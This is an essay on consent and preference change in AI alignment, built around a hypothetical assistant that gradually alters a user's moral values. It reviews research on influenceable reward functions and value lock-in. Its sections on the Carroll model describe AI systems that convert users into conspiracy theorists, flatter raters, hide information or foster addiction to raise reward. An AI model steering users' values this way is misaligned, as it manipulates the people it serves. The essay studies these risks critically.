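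The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes an older puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Every week he is paid $10,000 if he turns it up by an amount too small to feel, but he can never permanently turn it down. Each step seems worth taking, yet after a thousand of them he is in agony that no fortune could make up for. He at least knows that something has gone wrong, because he disliked pain all along, whereas Ruth at 2 thinks she has become a better person, as she asked.

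Perhaps nobody has wronged Ruth, since she agreed once in January and twelve times after that. People do reason their way by small steps to views that would once have shocked them, and a philosophy tutor who helps a student do this hasn't wronged the student. This is a good reply if nobody knew where the steps were leading, but a poor one if the company had watched thousands of users go from 8 to 2 and still asked Ruth for only half a point at a time. The company would then be getting her permission bit by bit for a change she would have refused outright, much like the researchers who exploit donors' ignorance.

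### Measuring from the starting point

The simplest way to prevent this is to measure every step from 8. The assistant could then take Ruth no further than 6.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a similar rule, bounded influence, which would limit both how quickly an AI system shifts a person's preferences and how much it shifts them in total. They measure the shift against the preferences the person would have developed under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The limit on total change matters most for Ruth, because half a point a month might satisfy any reasonable limit on speed.

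Their formulas don't quite match this description. Suppose Ruth would have stayed at 8 without the assistant, and let *D* be her distance from 8 each month. Kanwal and Tran require that *D* never exceed a maximum, and that the sum of *D* over all months stay within a budget. They present the maximum as a limit on speed, but it limits distance, so a maximum of half a point would never let her fall below 7.5. The sum also keeps growing as long as she stays changed. Her slide from 8 to 2 adds 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + … + 6 = 39 in its first year, while a half-point shift that lasts ten years adds 0.5 × 120 = 60. It would be simpler to cap *D* at 2, which is Ruth's own limit, and separately cap how much *D* may grow in a month.

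Even with better formulas, the rule gives Ruth's earlier self a veto. Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) describes a man whose values change in stages as he tries to become more altruistic. One reader of the post called this kind of rule safe but not ideal. A deeply racist person would never accept non-racist values, even if he would come to hold them just by learning more and thinking more clearly. The reader suggested allowing two or three steps and letting the person raise or lower that number later, but then the changed self would again decide how much further change to allow.

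A veto can also do harm when the world changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which each person's assistant pulls her towards its picture of her values, which is based on her past. A strong, inflexible pull stops people from adapting to new conditions and can lead to value lock-in. The model also allows for "trust traps", in which a user keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, while both lose touch with the world. If refugees arrived in Ruth's town in June, an assistant guarding her January values might talk her out of a sensible response.

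In this model the assistant's picture of the user is a running average, which moves part of the way towards the user's current values at each step. Ruth's baseline could work the same way. Suppose it starts at 8 and moves a tenth of the way towards her current view each month, and the assistant may never take her more than two points below it. She still passes 6 in the fifth month and still reaches 2, but in just under two years instead of one.

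### Asking again, or asking someone else

The assistant already asks Ruth every month, but only about the next half-point. It could ask about the whole change instead, by reminding her that she started at 8, once said she would refuse anything below 6, and is now at 6. This would help if she hadn't noticed how far she had come. It also respects her as the person who has to live with the answer. But the more she has changed, the less her old limit will matter to her, so the question becomes less effective as the need for it grows.

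An outside reviewer would not have changed along with her. The reviewer could be a friend, a panel, or one of the "algorithmic guardians" suggested in Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), which are personal AI assistants that would watch how other systems use someone's data. But Ruth's values would then depend on the reviewer's. A priest might stop her at 7, and a campaigner for foreign aid might let her go to 1. Biobanks largely avoid this problem because their reviewers can compare a study with written terms, but Ruth's reviewer would have only the word "better" to judge by.

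The January limit would probably work best as a signal for the assistant to pause. When Ruth reaches 6, the assistant would leave the subject alone for a few weeks and then ask her about the whole change. She would answer as a changed person, but she was willing in January to reach 6, so her earlier self has at least accepted the person who now decides. By the same reasoning, Ruth at 6 could authorise a move to 4, and Ruth at 4 could authorise a move to 2. She might therefore still end up at 2, but through three decisions whose size she could see rather than twelve she barely noticed.

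### Is she still free to withdraw?

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025), the academic chapter behind the Hugging Face article, describes three problems with consent to AI. The chapter is about people whose personal data companies use to train AI systems, but each problem has a counterpart in Ruth's case.

The scope problem is that people cannot foresee everything they are permitting. A voice actor who lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks can't anticipate everything the resulting model could say in his voice, such as hate speech or financial advice. Ruth can't foresee how the assistant will interpret "better" either. The actor would recognise the hate speech as something he never agreed to, but by the time the assistant questions what Ruth spends on her parents, its earlier changes to her values may lead her to think this is what she had in mind.

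The temporality problem is that people can't withdraw consent as quickly as they gave it, because their data has already shaped the model. Engineers can retrain the model or try "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data, but both are difficult on a large scale. Similarly, Ruth can stop the conversations at once, but her old values may not come back. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe "consent decay", in which the link between a permission and what people do under it weakens as the uses multiply. Ruth's permission also decays because she becomes less and less like the person she was when she gave it.

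The third problem, the autonomy trap, is that consent is meant to give people control over their lives but can enable systems that later reduce that control. For example, someone who agrees to share her financial history may find that an algorithm uses it to limit her access to credit or housing. She knows what she has lost because she still wants these things, whereas Ruth can still leave but no longer wants to.

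Ruth's right to withdraw is still real. She decides what happens next, and nobody is ignoring her protests, as they would under a Ulysses contract. A contented monk isn't a prisoner just because he no longer wants to leave the monastery. But the company can't infer much from her staying. If a research subject could leave at any time and doesn't, that is some evidence that she still accepts the study. Ruth's staying is much weaker evidence that she still accepts the changes, because the assistant may have removed her reasons for leaving. The company shouldn't treat an instruction that she never cancelled as one she keeps renewing.

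Leaving may be hard in practice too. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, contrasts research, where participants can nearly always revoke their consent, with unregulated consumer apps, where users have almost no meaningful way out. If Ruth's assistant also keeps her diary and pays her bills, she should be able to turn off the moral guidance and keep everything else. The permission could also expire every three months, whether or not she wanted it to, and she could renew it only by deciding again.

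### Permission for methods

Ruth's instruction specifies a vague outcome. She could instead specify the methods the assistant may use. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which concern what a person's preferences are or will be, from "preference-change preferences", which concern how they form. Someone with racist instincts who wishes he didn't have them has a meta-preference. If he also objects to losing them through subliminal messages, he has a preference-change preference. Franklin and colleagues argue that a change can give a person the preferences she wanted and still be wrong because of how it came about.

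They don't discuss standing permissions, but their distinction suggests better terms for one. Ruth could allow the assistant to offer her facts, arguments and questions, as long as it also gives her the best case for the other side. She could forbid it from being warmer when she agrees with it, or from steering her in ways it doesn't disclose. She could also require it to record every attempt to change her mind.

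These terms have a big advantage over any list of outcomes, because Ruth can understand them in January. She knows what it is like to lose an argument or fall for flattery, even though she doesn't know what it is like to live at 2. An outside reviewer could also check whether the terms were met without deciding how much Ruth should love her parents. And her earlier and later selves might both accept them, since a woman at 8 and a woman at 2 can disagree about family but both dislike being manipulated. Another reader of Armstrong's post made a related point about the wish to be more altruistic. The reader wrote that "more altruism" is not a single direction, but that asking for it through a specific and well-understood mechanism might at least expose the flaws.

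How we judge the twelve steps also depends on the assistant's methods. If it became a little colder toward Ruth whenever she mentioned her mother, she has grounds for complaint even at 7.5.

Preferences about methods can change as well. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) holds that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. Meta-preferences can still change, though, and the paper connects such changes with transformative experience. Ruth might come to think that a little flattery is worth accepting to save strangers' lives, and relax her terms. The assistant should at least never suggest that she do so.

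The terms are also hard to write. Every answer leaves something out, so a ban on selective emphasis would be difficult to enforce. People would also want different terms. Franklin and colleagues point out that some may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and Martin might choose music and photographs over arguments. Each user would have to write her own terms, but in practice most would accept the company's. Even those terms are better than "help me become a better person", especially if Ruth keeps her limit at 6 as an alarm.

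### People who agreed to nothing

If Ruth stops saving for her parents' care, they will suffer much of the harm, even though they didn't ask for her to be improved or give permission for it. Bruns and Winkler observe that consent "gives us authority only over our own affairs", so the company can't answer the parents by pointing to Ruth's instruction.

This doesn't mean it needed their permission. A son who loses his faith may hurt his mother deeply without wronging her, and it would be oppressive if relatives could veto each other's moral development. But whatever Ruth owed her parents in January, she still owes them at 2. They may also have a complaint against the company if it could foresee that users who changed as Ruth did would stop supporting people who relied on them. The company could easily reduce that risk by having the assistant ask who depends on the money before helping her give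 it away.

Ruth's new values may also spread to other people. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, everyone moves a little towards the average values of the people they know. Suppose Ruth's sister is at 8 and is close to four people, including Ruth, who all started at 8. Ruth's fall to 2 lowers their average to 6.5. If the sister closes a tenth of the gap each month, she moves by 0.15 points in the first month, which is ordinary influence between sisters. If the other three use the same assistant and also end up at 2, she moves by 0.6 points. That is a bigger change than the assistant ever asked Ruth to approve at once, and nobody has asked the sister to approve it.

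Teng and colleagues worry about this on a larger scale, since even subtle effects could add up when billions of people rely on chatbots. The Hugging Face article suggests that communities should make some decisions about AI together because individual consent cannot settle them, which would give the sister a say. However, a vote on which moral views an assistant may encourage could let a majority protect its prejudices. Many such votes would have gone against abolishing slavery. Voting on methods would be safer, for example by banning hidden steering for everyone, whatever views it promotes.

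## Can an AI system be designed to respect both earlier and later selves?

An AI system can respect both selves where they agree, for example if both dislike being manipulated. If they disagree about whether a change should happen, the system cannot satisfy both, and its designers have to decide whose judgment counts. They can make that decision without noticing, by choosing what to train the system to maximise.

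### A model in which the user's standard can change

Engineers often train an AI system by giving it a score, called a reward, and adjusting the system until it scores higher. The rule that sets the score, called the reward function, is meant to represent what the user wants and usually stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the system's actions can change the reward function.

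At each step of the model, the person is in a "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how she judges outcomes, including her values, beliefs and mood. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can score high in one state and low in another. The system's actions may change the world, the person's state, or both. A policy is a complete plan for how to act, and the horizon is the number of steps the system plans for.

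Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how she develops with how she would have developed if the system had always done nothing. This inaction baseline includes the changes she would have gone through anyway. If Ruth would have grown a little less devoted to her family after a quarrel with her mother, a system that kept her exactly as devoted as before would have influenced her. The definition also covers side effects, so it would count as influence the shift that Rahman and colleagues found after chats with an AI that had no persuasive aim.

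Doing nothing is hard to define for an assistant that Ruth consults every day. It could mean refusing to answer, or answering without ever mentioning morality. In an example about a recommendation system, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. These are the scores he would give each action:

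| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's ordinary self | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the designers add up the scores Bob gives at each moment. This seems considerate, since he is the one living through those moments. The first batch of conspiracy theories costs 100, because his ordinary self judges it, but each later batch earns 100. Over two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system converts him. (One of the paper's appendix tables lists conversion as the best policy at every horizon, but the scores show that it takes three steps.)

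Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states and no way back to the first. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Ruth's case meets this condition because she would rate her new life 9 and her present one 8. Suppose she rates the six months of the programme at 3 and every half-year after that at 9. Over three years, the total is 3 + 5 × 9 = 48 if the system changes her and 6 × 8 = 48 if it leaves her alone, so a system that planned any further ahead would change her.

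Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system with a longer horizon may learn to increase its reward by making users addicted.

One might object that Bob's penalty of −100 is too small, because his ordinary self should dread years as a conspiracy theorist more than a week as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that if his ordinary self may raise the penalty to prevent the conversion, the conspiracy theorist may raise his own scores to make it happen, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. Pettigrew's weighted averages face a similar problem when a later self is ecstatic.

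Carroll and colleagues call Bob's case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by the standards of every self he could become. They then describe Diana, whose scores are the same as Bob's. She is tired and on the sofa, scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

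Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least be tempted to let it nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can do both. An obvious objection is that the model omits important facts, such as that conspiracy theories tend to be false and exercise tends to be healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could collect every relevant fact and turn it into a score. Their doubt seems right for an assistant that deals with every part of someone's life. Even if it could be done, someone would have to decide which facts justified treating Bob and Diana differently.

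### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

The paper compares eight objectives, or rules for what the system should maximise. Bob's case doesn't reveal all their faults, so Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He has done nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate being one.

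The table shows what a system would do under each objective if Bob starts as his ordinary self and Derek starts as an ambitious non-poet.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops just before the end |
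| Natural-shifts reward | That of the selves he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
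| ParetoUD | That of every self he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Some of these objectives resemble the sources of legitimacy that philosophers discuss. Initial reward is like advance consent, final reward is like later approval, and ParetoUD is like unanimous consent from a person's possible selves. These comparisons are an interpretation, since nobody in the model gives or refuses permission.

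### Following the earlier self

A system that maximises initial reward does what the person wanted at the start, whatever she wants later. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If she later asked for help ordering fast food, this system would refuse. That might be right for Alice, for the same reasons that a hypnotist might refuse Ted a cigarette.

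However, "the start" is just the moment when the system learned what the person wanted. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. If he happens to return to his ordinary self, it turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a version of value lock-in that affects one person using one system. Asking Bob again from time to time what he wants may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

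Optimizing for initial reward can also change the values it is meant to satisfy. Derek's assistant makes him a poet because he wanted to be one, but he then stops wanting it. The assistant keeps him writing poems, although he now scores each day at −10. Someone who gave advance consent could at least have reserved the right to stop. Derek's earlier self has no reason to reserve that right for his later self, because the earlier self wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy.

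Initial reward still allows some changes, though. Martin wants to lose his hatred, so a system that served his present self would help him do so. The same system would leave Ruth alone, because she rates the new life 3 and her present one 8.

### Following the later self

Final reward is appealing because it uses hindsight, but it permits a system to manipulate people. Bob's system would turn him into a conspiracy theorist even if it planned only one step ahead, because his converted self rates the conversion 100, while his ordinary self rates inaction only 10. A system using final reward would also change Ruth, because the final score is 9 if it does and 8 if it doesn't.

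Derek's case shows that a system can also exploit the timing. His assistant makes him write poetry almost to the end and then lets him stop. Once he has gone back to admiring poets from a distance, he looks back on his years of poetry with approval. A company could do something similar by sending its satisfaction survey when users are likely to feel most grateful.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then earn a better score by flattering its readers or hiding information from them. The resemblance is loose, since the raters usually judge a single answer and don't use the chatbot for six months. It would be much closer if a company trained an assistant on how its users felt after a year.

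### Trying to avoid influence

Natural-shifts reward uses the standards a person would have come to hold without the system. This lets her values change, but only in ways they would have changed anyway, and those changes may be heavily influenced by advertisers or an overbearing family. It also works badly for Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone. The assistant makes him a poet to satisfy that ambition, even though he no longer has it.

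Under constrained real-time reward, the system serves the person from moment to moment but may not influence them at all. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves the system with nothing to do. Because a cognitive state includes beliefs, a strict version would stop an assistant from telling Ruth that fish feel pain if this changed her view of eating them.

With myopic reward, the system considers only the next step and the person's current standard. It leaves Bob alone if he is his ordinary self, but keeps supplying him with conspiracy content if he is already a conspiracy theorist. It also chooses clickbait, and it does not protect Ruth from moving from 8 to 2 in twelve small steps, since she found each one acceptable when she took it.

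Privileged reward avoids these problems if the designers can identify a correct self. One of Carroll and colleagues' examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But somebody has to work out what they would want, and a company that decided Ruth's wiser self was at 2 could use that decision to justify almost anything it did to get her there.

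### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without first deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. ParetoUD requires the system to choose a UD policy such that no other UD policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

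Bob's ordinary self vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing. Bob the conspiracy theorist would have hated this, but he never exists. His veto can only block an action, so he couldn't use it to make the system do anything for him.

In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every possible version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so ParetoUD has the assistant frighten him. But his own rating of his days falls from −1 to −5 once he is anxious and aiming for three. Each self compares the two amounts of water by its own fixed standard, so none objects to the change of standard that made him miserable.

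A bigger practical problem is that ParetoUD often permits only inaction, because every self the system could produce has a veto, including selves it never will produce. If an assistant could persuade Ruth to despise family loyalty, that possible Ruth might veto its helping her write a birthday letter to her mother. A more persuasive system could produce more selves with vetoes, so it would be allowed to do less.

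Martin would suffer most from this. He could become someone who goes back to the racist movement when his old friend rings, and that man would object to any help in leaving it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for Ruth's programme but not for Martin's.

Kanwal and Tran also think the rule is too cautious, but their explanation is mistaken. They write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD because it leaves a person's preferences unchanged. However, people's preferences change under inaction too, and the rule rejects inaction in Charlie's case.

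### Could permission be part of the design?

Like Pettigrew's averages, the model gives the same scores whether the company asks Ruth's permission or changes her secretly. A system that maximises initial reward therefore serves her earlier preferences but may not have her permission.

Rewarding the system when a person agrees to its influence would be a mistake, because it would give the system an incentive to talk her into agreeing. It would be better to make her permission a limit on what the system may do. Certain kinds of influence would be unavailable until she allowed them, and she could later withdraw her permission. The system would also need rules against steering her towards granting more.

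As a related improvement, Carroll and colleagues suggest letting each self score changes from one self to another. Ruth could then object to the company making her less devoted to her family, as well as to the life that would follow. This would describe her objection more accurately, but her later self could give the same change a high score, and a more expressive model doesn't settle whose score counts. The hard part is picking the objective, since Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have picked one, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function.

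### Assistants that pull people back

A system can also cause lock-in without trying to, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues where an assistant pulls its user towards a picture based on her past. At each step her values change according to this rule:

new value = old value + *α* × (assistant's picture − old value) + *w* × (what conditions favour − old value)

The user also changes slightly at random, and the people she knows pull on her too. In the standard settings, the strength of the assistant's pull (*α*) is 0.1, the rate at which she learns from the world (*w*) is 0.05, and at each step the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its picture of the user and the user herself.

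Suppose Ruth is at 6, the assistant's model of her is still at 8, and the arrival of refugees in her town pulls her towards 4. If we ignore chance and the influence of her friends, she moves to 6 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 6.1. She was learning to be more generous to strangers, but the assistant's influence more than cancelled out that change.

If conditions keep changing at a steady rate, her values remain (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) steps behind, where *λ* is the share of the gap that the assistant closes at each step. With the assistant she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without it. If a step were a week, those delays would be about nine months and about four and a half months. An assistant that updated its picture completely at every step would reduce the delay to 22 steps.

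Tomašev and colleagues' equations mostly describe a delay after a sudden change, although the researchers describe users as trapped. Under these equations, a single user would cover half the distance to her new values in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 with a standard one, and about 80 with one that pulls five times as hard. The researchers prove that the disturbance eventually dies out if conditions stop changing, because the assistant updates its picture of the user as she changes.

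Real lock-in requires that the assistant never update its picture of the user. If Ruth orders her assistant to treat her as an 8 for ever, and conditions favour 4, the same rule makes her settle at about 6.7 and stay there. So even the pact in which she asks to remain the same doesn't keep her at 8.

The delay could also affect institutions. In one extension of the model, institutions gradually adapt to what people value. If they adapt as fast as people learn from the world, the standard assistant cuts the long-run pace of change from a half to a third of what outside pressures alone would produce. The researchers call this double stagnation.

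They also prove that, for a single user under steady change, a stronger pull always makes things worse. The result is limited because the model assumes that conditions always favour the right values and that the assistant pulls only towards the past. They acknowledge that some social changes, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful, and that an assistant might then protect people by holding them to their old values.

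The proposed remedy has the same weakness. The assistant would influence its user's values less when they were far from those that conditions favoured, and return to normal once they were close. It would therefore need to know which values conditions favoured, or use a substitute measure. If a company used its own opinion as that measure, it would again be choosing a privileged self for its users.

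### Limits instead of a single score

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within limits. One is the cap on influence. The others concern inner coherence, later endorsement, accurate beliefs, and freedom to choose differently when the system is unsure what the person wants.

With limits, doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. A system that maximises gratitude always gains by producing more of it. If later endorsement is only one test among several, a change that exceeds the cap fails however grateful the person is afterwards.

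But most of the tests would not stop Ruth's assistant from moving her from 8 to 2. She endorses the result. Her everyday wants, goals, sense of who she is and deeper values may all agree by then, so the change could pass the test for inner coherence. The test for beliefs requires that the system not be expected to make factual errors worse, and an assistant can pass it by telling her only true stories about strangers. Preventing the change therefore depends mainly on the cap on influence and the requirement to keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran describe the latter requirement but don't turn it into a formula.

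They also leave open how large the cap should be and what to measure it against. They accept that comparing a person's change with what would happen without intervention is a poor standard when the person's existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence. Martin is such a case, because a small cap would preserve his hatred. A designer could give him a larger cap because he asked for this change, but that exception would depend on his permission, which the formulas don't include.

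### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant with such a broad role. Some preference changes are easy to deal with. If Ruth orders the cod because she doesn't know it has gone off, an assistant can serve the preference she would have if she knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, where the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Knowing more facts wouldn't let the assistant decide whether to side with Ruth at 8 or Ruth at 2.

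They propose that a general assistant should instead follow agreed standards for what a good assistant does. It should admit that some choices are hard, help people make informed decisions without claiming to know which option is best, and let their values grow without manipulating or restricting them. It should also respect other people, including Ruth's parents, whom most of the formulas leave out.

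This proposal is more promising than another formula, because Ruth's earlier and later selves could agree on standards of conduct, just as they could agree on the methods her assistant may use. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still say that values should change in "normatively acceptable" ways, and cite Ammann's account of legitimate change for support, so their proposal relies on an answer to the question that Carroll and colleagues found so hard. They want everyone with a stake to agree on the standards, but until that happens, the companies write them.

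### What developers have published

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use them for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". The October 2025 version also says humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. A charity that secretly paid to make Ruth more generous would presumably break the rule against manipulation. It is less clear whether the rule covers an assistant that changes her openly and gradually, at her own vague request.

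OpenAI has changed how it tries to put this into practice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Taken literally, this would discourage a chatbot from correcting someone who thinks the earth is flat. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February update, instead emphasises seeking the truth with users, helping them make their own decisions and not steering them with an agenda. That is a better rule for Ruth, because it allows argument but doesn't let someone else choose her conclusion.

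Companies also have to decide how strict such rules should be. Tomašev and colleagues quote Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which says that rules are predictable but can't anticipate every situation, while judgment can adapt. A ban on hidden steering of people's values could be a firm rule, but only judgment could settle whether a particular argument was too much for Ruth on a bad evening.

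Even a well-meant constitution could make users more alike. Tomašev and colleagues model a constitution as a fixed point towards which every assistant's picture of its user drifts. Suppose the constitution favours 5, Ruth's own circumstances favour 8, and the constitution and Ruth have equal influence on the assistant's picture of her. In the model's standard settings, Ruth ends up at 6.5. But this treats a constitution as a set of opinions about how people should live. A rule against manipulation favours neither 5 nor 8, and in the model it would weaken the assistant's pull on Ruth.

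OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company revises the document as it learns from how people use its models. It could use that process to look for unintended influence, since an assistant could move thousands of users from 8 to 2 by accident without breaking a rule against having an agenda. The company would have to follow long-term users and compare them with similar people who didn't have the assistant, which is about as close as anyone could come to measuring the inaction baseline. If the company found such a shift and left the assistant unchanged, it could no longer call the influence accidental.
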